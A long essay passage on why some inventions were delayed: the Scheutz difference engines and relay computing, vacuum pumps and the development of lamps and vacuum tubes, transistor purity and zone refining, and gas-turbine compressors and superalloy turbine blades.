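Georg Scheutz, a Swedish printer, read about Babbage's engine in 1834 and set out to make a simpler one. His son Edvard, a teenager when they began, did most of the building. They used hand tools and a primitive lathe, and finished a wooden-framed prototype in 1843. It had three differences instead of seven, and the Computer History Museum's *Georg & Edvard Scheutz* credits it with the first tables that a machine both calculated and printed.

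The Scheutzes' design did not need much of the precision that Babbage wanted, but their prototype brought them no orders. It sat in its case for seven years before they won a government grant for a bigger version in metal, which they completed in 1853. They sold it to the Dudley Observatory in Albany, New York, for £1,000, less than a fifteenth of what the British government had spent on Clement's engineering for Babbage's unfinished machine.

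The Scheutz engines were cheaper than Babbage's but less reliable. They lacked his devices for keeping the wheels in place. Dudley Observatory's *No Longer in the Collection* (2023) says that its engine was not reliable enough for constant use and that its usefulness depended on the person repairing it. Two directors kept it running, but two of their successors could not. The General Register Office in London used another Scheutz engine, built in 1859, for a life table published in 1864. That engine was also unreliable. The office never made the savings it had hoped for, and both Scheutzes died bankrupt.

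Linda Hall Library's *Pehr Georg Scheutz* describes the lack of interest as baffling, since the engines worked and somebody could easily have improved them. The reason may be that human calculators were still cheap enough. A more reliable engine would have cost more, and even the cheap one had not paid for itself. In Jason Crawford's terms, the difference engine had passed the technical gate by 1843 but not the market gate.

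### Relays and binary

Another way to avoid expensive gear wheels was to use electricity. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, argue that somebody could have built a programmable computer from relays in the 1850s or earlier. A relay is a switch worked by an electromagnet. Joseph Henry made one for signalling in 1831, and telegraph companies had made them common by the 1850s. Konrad Zuse, a German engineer, built a programmable relay computer in 1941 with 1,408 relays for its memory and about 1,200 for the rest. Freitas and Merkle think Babbage could have brought computers forward by almost a century if he had explored electrical designs and explained the benefits better.

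They make this argument in a book about molecular machines, to show that working on designs early can speed up a technology. The missing prerequisite was plausibly an idea, because relays do not need Clement's precision and telegraph makers were already producing them. But the claim rests on hindsight, and it assumes that early relays were cheap and reliable enough to use in thousands. A telegraph clerk can often spot a garbled letter, but a relay that sticks inside a computer may simply give a wrong answer. Suppose each of 2,600 relays switched ten times during a multiplication and stuck once in a million operations. The machine would make a mistake about once in every forty multiplications, or roughly every two minutes at the three seconds Zuse's computer took for each one.

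Zuse's example also supports a narrower claim than Freitas and Merkle's. They write about the "stored program" computer, which keeps its instructions in memory, but Zuse's early machines read theirs from punched tape. Any computer would also have needed customers, and the Scheutzes had struggled to find them for a much simpler machine.

Zuse had earlier tried to make mechanical computing easier by using binary numbers. *The Z1* (2014) describes his first computer, built from 1936 to 1938, as entirely mechanical. The machine used metal plates and rods with two positions, where Babbage had used wheels with ten digits. In principle this allows much looser tolerances. If a part slides 9 mm and has ten positions, they are 1 mm apart, and an error of half a millimetre makes the digit ambiguous. With two positions, the error can be nearly 4.5 mm before that happens.

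Binary has the drawback of longer numbers. A 31-digit decimal number needs 103 binary digits, so a binary version of Babbage's engine would have had more than three times as many places in each column and a much longer chain of carries. Babbage considered binary and several other number systems before choosing decimal, which Swade attributes to economy of design. If the engine was expensive because of its number of parts, decimal was a reasonable choice.

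Machining also limited Zuse's binary computers. According to *The Design Principles of Konrad Zuse's Mechanical Computers* (2016), his Z4 of 1945 still had a mechanical memory but used telephone relays for its logic. Until the late 1940s, he hoped that better mechanical manufacturing would let metal-plate memories compete with vacuum-tube ones.

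## Vacuum for lamps and electron tubes, purity for transistors

The main problem in making the vacuum tubes that beat Konrad Zuse's metal plates was leftover air, not inaccurate cutting. Makers of transistors later had similar trouble with stray atoms in a crystal. Both ideas were sound, but traces of unwanted matter spoiled the early devices. Several of the people involved also misunderstood what those traces were doing, which accounts for a good part of the delay.

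### What leftover air does to a filament

An incandescent lamp contains a filament, a thin conductor that glows when a current heats it. A glowing carbon filament soon burns through in air, even inside a sealed bulb. The air in a 100 cubic centimetre bulb contains about 21 cubic centimetres of oxygen, enough to burn 10 milligrams of carbon. Tyne (1977), in *Saga of the Vacuum Tube*, describes an early filament 4.5 cm long and half a millimetre thick, which would have weighed about 15 milligrams. It would have failed as soon as it burned through at one point, before all its carbon was gone.

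If a pump removes all but a thousandth of the air, the remaining oxygen can burn only a hundredth of a milligram of the filament, which the filament could survive. But the glass and metal parts hold more gas, which escapes when they get hot. From 1869 the German physicist Hittorf heated his glass tubes "as far as the glass will stand it" to drive this gas out, and sealed them before he stopped the pump.

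Leftover gas can also blacken the bulb. In a lamp with a tungsten filament, water vapour reacts with the hot metal to form tungsten oxide and hydrogen. The oxide travels to the glass, where the hydrogen removes its oxygen, leaving a dark film of tungsten and re-forming the water. The water can then repeat the cycle, so a tiny amount can move a lot of metal.

The average distance a molecule travels between collisions is a useful measure of a vacuum. For a gas at pressure p and absolute temperature T, it is kT/(√2πd²p), where d is the molecule's diameter and k is Boltzmann's constant. For air at room temperature, with a diameter of 0.37 nanometres, this gives about 0.07 micrometres at atmospheric pressure. At a millionth of that pressure, the distance is a million times longer, about 7 cm, which is wider than an ordinary bulb. Molecules then hit the glass more often than they hit each other,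 and anything that leaves the filament can travel straight to the glass.

Thomas Edison saw the effect in his lamps. Carbon from the filament darkened the glass, except along a thin line where one leg of the filament blocked carbon from the other.

### Two centuries of leaky pistons

Otto von Guericke invented the air pump in the seventeenth century. His pumps could probably get down to about 0.8 torr (normal air pressure is 760 torr) after relays of strong men had worked them for several hours. Piston pumps hardly improved after that, and in 1853 the French physicist Edmond Becquerel could still reach only 3 or 4 torr.

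Mercury could replace the piston and its valves. Because mercury is liquid, it fits any glass tube, so the tube needs no accurate boring. Inventors tried to make mercury pumps from 1722 onwards, but the first for which Tyne gives a pressure is the one Heinrich Geissler, a glass-blower in Bonn, made in 1855. In Hermann Sprengel's pump of 1865, drops of mercury fell down a narrow tube and carried air away between them.

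| Pump or tube | Date | Pressure (torr) | Distance between collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Guericke's piston pump | 1600s | 0.8 | 0.06 mm |
| Geissler's first mercury pump | 1855 | 0.1 | 0.5 mm |
| Geissler's pump, improved | later | 0.01 | 5 mm |
| Toepler's version of it | later | 0.006 | 8 mm |
| Sprengel's pump, improved | after 1865 | 0.0005 | 10 cm |
| Gaede's molecular pump | on sale 1912 | 0.00001 | 5 m |
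| General Electric's rectifier tubes | by 1915 | 0.0000005 | 100 m |

The pressures are the lowest that each design reached, and the distances are calculated from the formula. Sprengel's design was the first to make the distance greater than the width of a bulb.

### Was the lamp waiting for the pump?

Humphry Davy made platinum glow with an electric current in 1802. Over the next seventy years several people tried platinum, iridium and carbon in a vacuum or an inert gas, but none of their lamps lasted. Anderson and Saby write in *The electric lamp* that getting a good vacuum was probably the biggest problem, and that nobody had a powerful, steady supply of electricity until dynamos arrived in the 1870s. Edison's carbonised thread burned for 40 hours in October 1879, before a deliberate test at too high a voltage destroyed it. In England, Joseph Swan had also settled on carbon.

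In The Roots of Progress, Jason Crawford credits Edison's laboratory with inventing the light bulb. He counts only practical devices as inventions, and earlier bulbs burned out too soon or used expensive materials such as platinum.

The pump doesn't seem to have been the last obstacle, since Sprengel's design was fourteen years old by 1879 and the dynamo was newer. Brian Potter, who has surveyed delays in invention, argues that a team working on lamps could have invented Sprengel's pump along the way. That is plausible, since the pump needed mercury and glass tubing, which barometer-makers had used for two centuries. But people had tried to make mercury pumps for well over a century before Geissler's, so the job cannot have been easy. A lamp team in 1840 would also have had only batteries to power its lamps, and probably few customers willing to pay for them.

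One of Edison's main contributions needed no new tool. He wanted lamps that people could switch separately, so he connected them side by side across the same two wires and gave each filament a high resistance, initially about 130 ohms. Most of his rivals preferred low resistance. For a lamp of given power, the heat wasted in the supply wires is inversely proportional to the filament's resistance. A 1.3-ohm lamp of the same power would have wasted a hundred times as much heat in the same wires, or needed far thicker copper.

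### Putting gas back in

Tungsten filaments arrived in 1904 and gave more than five times as much light per watt as Edison's first carbon thread, but their bulbs still went black. Most people at General Electric's laboratory thought a better vacuum would prevent this. Irving Langmuir, a chemist who joined in 1909, deliberately made the vacuum worse by letting in one gas after another to see what each did (Tyne, 1944, *The Saga of the Vacuum Tube*). He found that in a well-pumped lamp the blackening came from tungsten evaporating off the filament, which would happen even in a perfect vacuum.

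Better pumps could therefore not improve the lamp any further, so Langmuir filled it with nitrogen at about atmospheric pressure. Tungsten atoms leaving the filament now hit gas molecules almost at once, and many bounced back to it. Rising gas carried others to the top of the bulb, where the dark film they formed blocked less light.

The gas also carried heat away from the filament. Lamptech describes two lamps with identical filaments on the same supply, in which the filament in a vacuum glows brightly and the one in a mixture of argon and nitrogen does not. Langmuir's lamp made up for the heat loss by running its filament hotter without shortening its life. His patent, *Incandescent electric lamp* (1916), gives a consumption of 0.7 to 0.8 watts per candle, compared with at least 1 watt for ordinary tungsten lamps with the same life. Later versions used half a watt per candle.

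In principle, Edison's generation could have used gas filling instead of the mercury pump. A piston pump that reaches 1 torr leaves 1/760 of the air behind. Filling the bulb with nitrogen and pumping it out again leaves 1/760 of that, or less than two millionths of the original air. But the nitrogen would have had to be very pure, and lamp-makers lacked a way to purify it. If it contained 0.1% oxygen, a bulb filled to atmospheric pressure would hold over four times as much oxygen as one emptied by von Guericke's pump. Even after Langmuir's success, lamp-makers had to wait for the right gas. They switched from nitrogen to argon only in 1918, when argon became available in volume.

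### Old lamps from a cabinet

While studying the blackening of his bulbs, Edison put a metal plate inside one. A current crossed the vacuum when he connected the plate to the positive end of the filament, but not when he connected it to the negative end. The hot filament was giving off electrons, which physicists did not identify until 1897. In 1883 Edison applied for a patent on the lamp as a voltage indicator, but he did little more with the discovery.

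John Ambrose Fleming, who had advised Edison's company in London, showed in 1896 that such a lamp converted alternating current into one-way current. By 1904 he was working for Marconi's wireless company. He was going deaf and wanted to read signals on a galvanometer, which responded only to one-way current. That October he remembered the lamps, took them out of a cabinet and tried them on wireless oscillations, and they worked the same evening.

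The vacuum in Fleming's "valve" had therefore been good enough since at least 1896. The device had little use before wireless, and even afterwards it made little practical difference because it was less sensitive than crystals and other rival detectors.

### Why gas ruined the amplifier

In late 1906 the American inventor Lee de Forest ordered tubes with a wire grid between the filament and the plate. A small voltage on the grid could control a larger current flowing to the plate, so the tube, which he called the Audion, could amplify. At first, however, de Forest managed to use it only as a wireless detector.

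De Forest thought gas carried the current, and he told engineers in 1906 that the Audion "loses its sensitiveness" if too much gas was pumped out. The lamp-maker H. W. McCandless emptied the bulbs with a Geissler pump and judged the vacuum by the sound of falling mercury. A little gas did help in detecting wireless signals, because at certain voltages it made the current change sharply in response to a weak signal. But the right settings were hard to find and hold, and no two tubes were quite alike. De Forest's company sold two grades, which it could tell apart only by testing the finished tubes. The filaments of early Audions lasted 35 to 100 hours.

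An amplifier for telephone lines needed a higher voltage, but at higher voltages the tube filled with a blue haze, distorted speech and lost much of its amplification. This happened because electrons were hitting gas molecules left in the tube. Electrons are so small and fast that they travel about 5.7 times as far between collisions as gas molecules do. At 0.01 torr, about the best vacuum a Geissler pump could produce, electrons travel an average of 28 mm between collisions. De Forest's plates in 1906 stood about 2 mm from the filament, so by this rough calculation about 7% of the electrons would have hit a molecule on the way across.

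If the voltage is above about 15 volts, such a collision can knock an electron out of the molecule and leave a positive ion. The ion is some 50,000 times as heavy as an electron and moves about 230 times more slowly, so while it drifts across the gap it cancels the charge of about 230 electrons. If every collision made an ion, the ions would carry sixteen times the charge needed to cancel that of all the electrons in the gap (0.07 collisions per electron × 230). Many collisions make no ion, but one in sixteen would be enough. The grid works by electric repulsion and attraction, so it then loses control. At 0.00001 torr, only one electron in 14,000 hits a molecule, and the ions cancel less than 2% of the charge.

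### The pump and the theory arrive together

In October 1912 de Forest demonstrated the Audion to Western Electric, which made equipment for the Bell telephone system. Harold Arnold, a physicist there who had studied electrons under Robert Millikan, saw it on 1 November and recognised that the gas inside it was a fault. Within a month, one of his assistants had used electricity to improve the vacuum in an Audion until it worked at over 80 volts.

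Arnold's group then bought a molecular pump designed by Wolfgang Gaede, which had just gone on sale, and used it to make tubes that worked at over 200 volts. *Vacuum Technology for Ion Sources* (2014) explains that gas molecules in such a pump strike a fast-moving wall, stick to it briefly and leave with some of its motion, so they drift towards the outlet. This works properly only when the molecules hit the wall more often than they hit each other. In a channel 1 mm deep, that means a pressure below about 0.05 torr, so an ordinary pump has to remove most of the gas first and keep clearing the outlet. The molecular pump was a serial step because it could not work properly without the earlier pumps.

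Western Electric put its tubes into service on the line between New York and Washington in October 1913. By 1915 it had a tube that lasted about 4,500 hours. The improvement came partly from the vacuum and partly from a sturdier structure and a long filament coated with metal oxides, which gave off electrons at a lower temperature.

Langmuir was making similar tubes at General Electric, and he worked out why they conducted. Many specialists had expected that no current would cross a perfect vacuum. Langmuir's colleague William Coolidge, whose X-ray tubes sometimes stopped working, blamed a vacuum that had become too good. In November 1912 Langmuir wrote in his notebook that electrons leaving a hot filament form a cloud around it. The cloud's negative charge holds back the electrons behind it, so a low voltage draws only a small current. The current rises with the voltage to the power 1.5,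 so doubling the voltage gives about 2.8 times the current. Engineers could therefore get more current by raising the voltage instead of letting in gas.

Gaede's pump clearly helped, but the belief that the tube needed gas probably caused more of the delay. In his 1904 patent, Fleming had already called for the highest possible vacuum and for heating the bulb during pumping. James Dewar had reached high vacuums in the late nineteenth century with charcoal and liquid air, though Western Electric could not get enough liquid air nearby. With enough liquid air and Langmuir's theory, somebody could probably have made a good amplifying tube in 1907.

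Crawford argues that nobody could have built a practical computer before the tube amplifier, which he dates to 1907. He thinks it plausible, though less certain, that more reliable tubes were also necessary, and the lifetimes above make this look quite likely. ENIAC had over 17,000 tubes. If each had lasted 100 hours, as the better Audions did, one would have failed about every 21 seconds. With tubes like Western Electric's of 1915, one would have failed every 16 minutes.

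### An amplifier without a vacuum

Julius Lilienfeld, a physicist then working in Germany, had deduced the same voltage law from experiments in 1910, and he commented sharply on Langmuir's paper about it. In October 1926 he filed an American patent for an amplifier that needed no vacuum. He proposed using a voltage on a third electrode to control the current through a layer of copper sulphide.

Copper sulphide is a semiconductor, a material that conducts through a fairly small number of mobile charges. A voltage on a nearby metal plate should attract or repel these charges and so raise or lower the current, much as a grid does in a tube. Engineers now call this device a field-effect transistor. The Computer History Museum's *1926* finds no record of a working one by either Lilienfeld or Oskar Heil, a German engineer who patented a similar idea in the 1930s. In 1938 two physicists at Göttingen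 got amplification from a crystal of potassium bromide, but only for signals of about one cycle per second, which was too slow for practical use.

At Bell Telephone Laboratories, William Shockley had the idea of a semiconductor amplifier in December 1939. Walter Brattain and others built devices under his direction, but none amplified. Shockley tried again after the war, but that attempt also failed.

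By then he could get much purer material. Radar receivers needed millions of small semiconductor rectifiers, and the work of developing them had produced silicon of 99.999% purity by the end of the war, according to the Computer History Museum's *1941*. Purdue University had made high-purity germanium. The new failure therefore suggests that impurities inside the crystal were not the only cause.

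In 1946 John Bardeen, a theorist who had joined the group, calculated that the surface could be the cause. Atoms inside a crystal are bonded to neighbours on every side, but those at the surface have leftover bonds that can trap charges. The trapped charges shield the interior from the plate's electric field. An ordinary air gap can sustain a field of about 3 million volts per metre before a spark jumps, and a field that strong draws about 17 billion charges to each square centimetre of the surface. The same area of silicon has roughly 700 trillion surface atoms, so if one in 40,000 has a bond that traps a charge, the traps can hold all the charge that the plate attracts, and the current hardly changes.

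Bell's researchers avoided the surface problem by changing the device. In 1947 Bardeen and Brattain made the point-contact transistor by pressing metal points onto a slab of Purdue's germanium. One contact injected charges into the crystal and another collected them, so the device did not depend on an outside field penetrating it. Lilienfeld's patents had been forgotten for nearly two decades, according to IEEE-USA InSight, but they now affected what Bell could claim in its own patents.

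### Cleaning a crystal by melting it

The first transistor worked with materials left over from radar, but factories needed purer materials to make transistors alike. A cubic centimetre of germanium contains about 4.4 × 10²² atoms, and at room temperature heat frees about 2.4 × 10¹³ electrons in it. At 99.999% purity, foreign atoms could supply about 18,000 times as many charges as heat does. A manufacturer who adds a measured trace of antimony to set the conductivity cannot predict the result if the germanium already contains a larger, unknown amount of another impurity.

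Ordinary chemical analysis could not detect the traces of impurity that affect transistors, as Radio-Electronics' *99.99999999 Percent Pure Crystals* (1959) points out. A test that certifies a metal as 99.95% pure may miss one foreign atom in 2,000, while one in ten million can change how a transistor behaves. Measuring the crystal's electrical resistance was a far more sensitive test.

William Pfann, a chemical engineer at Bell, solved the purity problem in 1950–51 with zone refining. He moved a long tube of germanium slowly through a row of heating coils, so that several short molten zones travelled along the bar. As the back of each zone froze, most impurities stayed in the liquid and were carried towards the far end. If the freezing solid takes up an impurity at a tenth of its concentration in the liquid, one pass cuts the impurity at the starting end to a tenth, and a second cuts it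 to about a seventieth. Chemists had long purified substances by crystallising them repeatedly, but that cost too much for ordinary products. Zone refining could melt a bar many times in a single trip through the coils. The Computer History Museum's *1951* puts the remaining impurities at as little as one part in ten billion. In germanium, that is about one foreign atom for every five electrons freed by heat.

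Pfann could have done this much earlier. In 1939 he had wanted to spread antimony evenly through a lead ingot, so he melted a short length, added the antimony to it and moved the furnace along. He recalled in *Zone Refining* that this had seemed "such an obvious idea" that he assumed everybody knew it. He went back to the idea after the war, when Shockley was pressing Bell's materials researchers for single crystals of extremely pure germanium. Shockley wanted single crystals because the boundaries between grains, like a surface, have broken bonds and trap charges. The equipment was a furnace, a tube and something to move one past the other, so the delay of about eleven years came from the war and from nobody needing such pure material.

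Lilienfeld's device took much longer. In the 1920s he lacked both pure materials and a theory of semiconductors, which physicists began to work out only around 1931. A theorist who suspected the surface in 1939 might have saved Shockley several years of failed experiments, but knowing about the traps did not remove them. Electronics Notes' *Invention of the FET* attributes the failures to the germanium and copper compounds that Bell's group used as well as to the surface. A transistor of the kind Lilienfeld had patented, with the controlling plate insulated from the semiconductor, first worked well in silicon in about 1960, after its makers grew a layer of oxide on the crystal that tied up most of the loose bonds. Most of the roughly fourteen years since Bardeen's explanation had gone on learning how to treat a silicon surface.

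## Metals that stay strong in a gas turbine

John Barber patented a gas turbine in England in 1791, but no aircraft flew on one until 1939. The gas turbine is a standard example of an invention delayed by the lack of a better metal, and weak steel was one cause of the delay, but inefficient compressors were probably a bigger one. Metal became the main limit after the first jets had flown, when engineers wanted engines that ran hotter and lasted longer.

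### When a turbine can drive its own compressor

In a gas turbine, a compressor squeezes air, fuel burns in the compressed air, and the hot gas expands through a turbine, a wheel with blades around its rim. The turbine drives the compressor through a shaft, and only the power left over can run a generator or, in a jet engine, throw the exhaust out at high speed.

Suppose that air enters at an absolute temperature T₁, the compressor multiplies its pressure by r, and burning fuel heats it to T₃ before it reaches the turbine. Compression heats air, and a perfect compressor would multiply its temperature by r^0.286. The work needed per kilogram is proportional to the temperature rise, T₁(r^0.286 − 1), and a real compressor of efficiency ηc needs T₁(r^0.286 − 1)/ηc. A turbine of efficiency ηt gives back ηt T₃(1 − 1/r^0.286). The turbine's work exceeds the compressor's when

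ηc × ηt × T₃/T₁ > r^0.286

This leaves out smaller effects, such as the pressure lost in the combustion chamber. For a pressure ratio of 4 and air at 288 K (15 °C), the right-hand side is about 1.49. If the compressor and turbine are each 60% efficient, the gas must be hotter than 1,189 K (916 °C) for the engine to produce any useful power. At 70% the threshold drops to 873 K (600 °C), and at 85% to 592 K (319 °C). An engineer can therefore compensate for weak steel with better aerodynamics.

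### Thirty-four years at the same temperature

Crang, in *A Short History of the Gas Turbine*, calculates that a 78% efficient turbine and a 68% efficient compressor would produce no net power with gas at 1,000 °F (811 K) and a pressure ratio of 4. The inequality gives almost the same temperature, 807 K. Crang doubts that builders in the early 1900s had components even that efficient.

The table applies the inequality to five designs, assuming an intake temperature of 288 K. The break-even column gives the efficiency that the compressor and turbine would each have needed just to keep the machine turning.

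| Design | Pressure ratio | Gas temperature | Break-even efficiency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolze, 1900–04 | 2.5 | 400 °C | 75% | barely ran |
| Armengaud and Lemale, 1905 | 3.85 | 560 °C | 71% | almost no output |
| Von Ohain's plan, 1934 | 3 | 650–760 °C | 62–65% | led to the first jet flight |
| Neuchâtel power station, 1939 | 4.2 | 550 °C | 73% | 4,000 kW |
| Whittle's W.1, 1941 | about 4 | 718 °C | 66% | flew |

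Franz Stolze's machine in Berlin had an axial compressor, in which rows of small blades push the air along the shaft. Charles Parsons, the steam-turbine pioneer, had reached only 60% efficiency with this type by 1907. With a compressor like that, Stolze would have needed a turbine that was 93% efficient. Compressors are harder to design than turbines because the air has to slow down as its pressure rises, and it easily breaks away from the blades. The gas in a turbine speeds up, which is much easier to achieve.

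In Paris, René Armengaud and Charles Lemale used a centrifugal compressor with 25 spinning wheels that flung air outwards. Meher-Homji's *The Historical Evolution of Turbomachinery* reprints their test results, which show a net output of "practically nil" with gas at 1,040 °F (560 °C). Armengaud and Lemale were already cooling the turbine wheel with water. They also cooled the air during compression, which reduces the work needed to compress it, so their compressor was probably less efficient than the break-even figure suggests.

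The Norwegian engineer Ægidius Elling got better results with worse metal. According to NTNU's *Father of the Gas Turbine*, the turbine he built in 1903 was made of plain cast steel and took in gas at only 400 °C. Elling sprayed water between the compressor stages to reduce the work needed to compress the air. *Centenary of the First Gas Turbine to Give Net Power Output* (2004) puts the net output at 11 horsepower, rising to 44 the next year. The engine worked, but Elling had no industrial backing and was still improving it in 1932, when it produced about 75 horsepower.

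Hans Holzwarth, a German engineer, tried to avoid relying on a compressor. He burned the fuel in closed chambers, so that the explosion raised the pressure. The turbines worked, but they needed elaborate valves, and his second, designed for 1,000 horsepower, produced 200. Crang thinks the enormous effort to improve them led German engineers to neglect the simpler type.

The Swiss firm Brown Boveri, which had made the compressor for Armengaud and Lemale, built the Neuchâtel gas turbine 34 years after their test. Its gas was slightly cooler than theirs. According to the firm's own history, Brown Boveri (1941), the turbine produced 16,000 kW and the compressor used 12,000 kW of that. Those figures imply that each part was about 84% efficient. The firm had learned to treat compressor blades as small aircraft wings after its French associates applied aerofoil theory to windmills. It then sold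 about 80 axial compressors for a new type of boiler, and those sales paid for much of its practice in building them.

Aerofoil theory barely existed when Stolze was building his machine, so even a cleverer designer would have had to develop much of it first. Steel also mattered, because a power station needs blades that last for years. Brown Boveri blamed the failure in Paris on both the compressor and the lack of good heat-resisting steels.

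Better aerodynamics could make up for weaker metal only up to a point, because compressors and turbines cannot be more than 100% efficient. At a pressure ratio of 4, a perfect compressor and turbine with gas entering the turbine at 550 °C would produce less useful work per kilogram of air than 85% efficient ones with gas entering at 800 °C.

### The first jets flew on steel

Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, applied for a patent on a jet engine in January 1930. The Air Ministry and several firms turned it down. In *The Whittle Jet Propulsion Gas Turbine* (1945), he recalled that the main argument against gas turbines was that no metal could withstand gas hot enough to leave useful power after the losses. Whittle thought the critics were wrong to assume that the losses had to stay so large.

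He also saw that flying would help. The air high in the atmosphere is at about 217 K, which lowers the break-even temperature by a quarter. The aircraft's speed provides some of the compression with little loss. The turbine only has to drive the compressor, so the rest of the expansion avoids the turbine's losses.

Whittle assumed a compressor efficiency of 80%, when the general view was that he would be lucky to get 65%. He planned to raise the pressure fourfold in a single stage, although the largest increase he knew of was two and a half times. For five years he could not find backers. His company, Power Jets, started in March 1936 with £2,000. The first engine ran on 12 April 1937, with turbine blades of a heat-resisting steel called Stayblade. After the first tests Whittle listed four main defects: an inefficient compressor, unwanted heating of the intake air, bad combustion and friction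 in the turbine nozzle. None of these was a failure of the metal, although the engine had not yet reached full speed.

Hans von Ohain, a doctoral student at Göttingen, had worked out his own jet engine by 1934. The aircraft maker Ernst Heinkel hired him, and Heinkel's He 178 made the first jet flight on 27 August 1939. Whittle's W.1 flew on 15 May 1941. Bose (2012), in *Materials and Structural Problems*, gives the engine's gas temperature as 718 °C and says its blades were also steel.

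The United States had better high-temperature alloys than either country, because its engineers had spent years developing exhaust-driven turbines that supplied aircraft engines with compressed air. Yet it was behind on jets, which Sims, in *A History of Superalloy Metallurgy for Superalloy Metallurgists*, blames on government ignorance and corporate selfishness. The American delay despite better alloys is good evidence that metal was not the limiting factor for a first jet flight.

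Making engines that lasted was a different matter. The W.2B, the version of Whittle's engine meant for production, kept breaking its turbine blades. In July 1942 General Electric sent over blades of a nickel alloy, Hastelloy B, which were better than the British steel ones. The British nickel alloy Nimonic 80, which dates from 1941, followed soon afterwards. (Germany was short of nickel and had to design its Jumo 004 engine accordingly.)

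### Creep

The blades were failing under a combination of heat and load. At the design speed of 17,750 revolutions a minute, each gram of blade in Whittle's first turbine would have pulled on the wheel like a 63 kg weight, about 63,000 times the force of gravity. A steel blade can carry such a load indefinitely when cold, but when hot it creeps, stretching slowly under the steady load until it touches the casing or breaks.

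Creep happens because heat lets atoms jump to new positions. Metal normally consists of many small crystals, or grains, set at different angles. In a hot blade, the grains slide past one another and small holes open along their boundaries.

The jumps become much more frequent as the temperature rises. In 1952 F. R. Larson and James Miller of General Electric published a rule that engineers still use to estimate how this affects a part's life. For a given metal under a given load, T(20 + log t) stays roughly constant, where T is the temperature in kelvins, t is the time to failure in hours and the logarithm is to base 10. For a blade that lasts 1,000 hours at 1,000 K, the constant is 1,000 × (20 + 3), or 23,000. If the temperature rises by 5%, to 1,050 K, 20 + log t must fall to 21.9, so the blade lasts about 80 hours, less than a tenth as long.

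The same rule lets engineers speed up their tests. Modern jet engines run for around 25,000 hours between overhauls. If a blade has to last that long at 1,000 K, the equivalent test at 1,100 K takes about 150 hours, or six days instead of nearly three years.

The shortcut has a serious weakness, because alloys also change internally over time. In the 1950s metallurgists added so many strengthening elements to nickel alloys that long, brittle plates slowly grew inside them during use, and parts cracked early. A short test at a higher temperature can miss a change like this if the plates don't form at that temperature. The constant is also only approximately 20 and varies between alloys.

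### What nickel alloys have inside them

Chromium helped Whittle's steel resist heat by forming a protective layer of oxide. The nickel alloys that replaced the steel were early superalloys, which stay strong near their melting points and are usually based on nickel or cobalt. Nickel has the advantage that its crystal structure stays the same from room temperature until it melts.

In 1929 two groups of researchers each added a little titanium and aluminium to a well-known alloy of 80% nickel and 20% chromium, which made it much more resistant to creep. The additions formed tiny crystals of a nickel-aluminium compound, now called gamma-prime, whose atoms line up with those of the surrounding metal. Metal also creeps when defects move through its grains, and the crystals obstruct that movement.

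Nobody suspected that these crystals existed until about 1940, and metallurgists could not see them properly until they had electron microscopes in the 1950s. They improved the alloys anyway by trying recipes and measuring the results, much as John Hadley had done with his telescope mirrors. It took about thirteen years to get from the discovery to Nimonic 80 blades in a jet engine, though for most of that time there were no jet engines.

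The next improvement was melting the metal in a vacuum, which became commercially practical in about 1950. Titanium and aluminium react with air, so adding more of them in an open furnace left specks of oxide in the metal. Vacuum melting avoided this and also removed impurities. By the 1980s, gamma-prime often made up as much as half of a nickel alloy. According to Sims, many metallurgists regard vacuum melting as the most important development in the field.

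Schafrik and Sprague's *Superalloy Technology* connects the arrival of vacuum melting to new commercial pumps that could hold a pressure of 10 micrometres of mercury (0.01 torr). Heinrich Geissler's improved glass pump had reached the same pressure in the nineteenth century, but he was emptying small bulbs, while a steelworks had to keep air out of a large furnace full of molten metal.

Vacuum melting made the steel for jet-engine bearings much cleaner, but a few bearings still failed very early, which nobody had predicted. Engineers traced these failures to bits of ceramic that had worn off the vacuum furnace's lining. They solved the problem by melting the steel a second time, with an electric arc in a vacuum.

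### Getting rid of the boundaries

By the 1960s the weakest places in a blade were the boundaries between its grains, especially those running across the blade, because the load pulls them apart. Frank VerSnyder thought of casting blades without these crosswise boundaries while at General Electric, which did nothing with the idea. He developed it at Pratt & Whitney, a rival engine-maker, and had patented it by 1966.

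Foundry Management & Technology's *Appreciate the Significance of Single-Crystal Turbine Blades* describes directional solidification, a way of casting turbine blades. Workers pour molten alloy into a hot ceramic mould standing on a water-cooled copper plate inside a vacuum chamber. Crystals start to form on the plate. The mould then moves slowly down out of its heated enclosure, so the metal freezes from the bottom up and the crystals grow into long columns running the length of the blade.

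The new structure let blades run about 25 °C hotter. Under the Larson-Miller rule, blades with that extra capability would last nearly three times as long at around 1,250 K if the temperature stayed the same. Pratt & Whitney first used the blades in a production engine in 1969, in the J58 that powered the SR-71 spy plane. Airliners began using them in 1974.

While casting these blades, the researchers found that fewer crystals grew past a right-angle bend near the bottom of the mould, and fewer still grew past two bends. A spiral channel, which they nicknamed the pigtail, let only one crystal through, and that crystal grew to fill the mould.

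The first single-crystal blades used existing alloys containing carbon, boron and zirconium. These elements strengthen grain boundaries, but in a blade with no grain boundaries they only formed hard particles that made the blade more likely to crack. By the early 1970s metallurgists had removed these elements, which also raised the alloy's melting point. Single-crystal blades went into fighter engines in the 1970s and into an airliner engine certified in 1982. They can last up to nine times as long as ordinary cast blades under creep and repeated heating.

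Foundry Management & Technology puts the time from concept to product at about ten years, which it calls relatively quick. The laboratory had more than 200 staff at its peak. Several of the steps had to come in order. Casting the columns required a vacuum furnace. The pigtail came out of experiments with columns, and a better theorist might have thought of it sooner but would still have needed the foundry. Nobody could test an alloy designed for single crystals until someone could cast those crystals.

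### Keeping the blade cooler than the gas

Gas temperatures have risen far beyond what any alloy could withstand without cooling. In high-performance jet engines the gas entering the turbine can now exceed 1,650 °C, over 900 °C hotter than in the W.1, and in military engines it can reach about 1,980 °C. Ordinary cast superalloys soften and melt between about 1,240 and 1,370 °C, so engineers have to keep the blades cooler than the gas.

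To do this, they take some air from the compressor and send it through passages inside each blade. The air leaves through small holes and spreads over the surface as a thin, cooler film. By 1941 Brown Boveri had already developed a blade protected by a layer of air for aircraft superchargers. A compressor that is 87% efficient and raises the pressure fortyfold delivers the cooling air at about 630 °C, hotter than the gas that drove the turbine at Neuchâtel. Cooling the blades this way also uses some of the engine's power, because the engine has already done work to compress the air.

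Cooling the blades let designers work around the limits of the metal, but it needed new manufacturing methods. At first workers drilled the cooling passages, which was slow and expensive. Foundries later formed the passages during casting, using ceramic cores of the same shape. A core had to keep its shape in molten superalloy, yet come out afterwards without damaging the blade, so foundries used a ceramic that dissolves in a hot caustic liquid under pressure.

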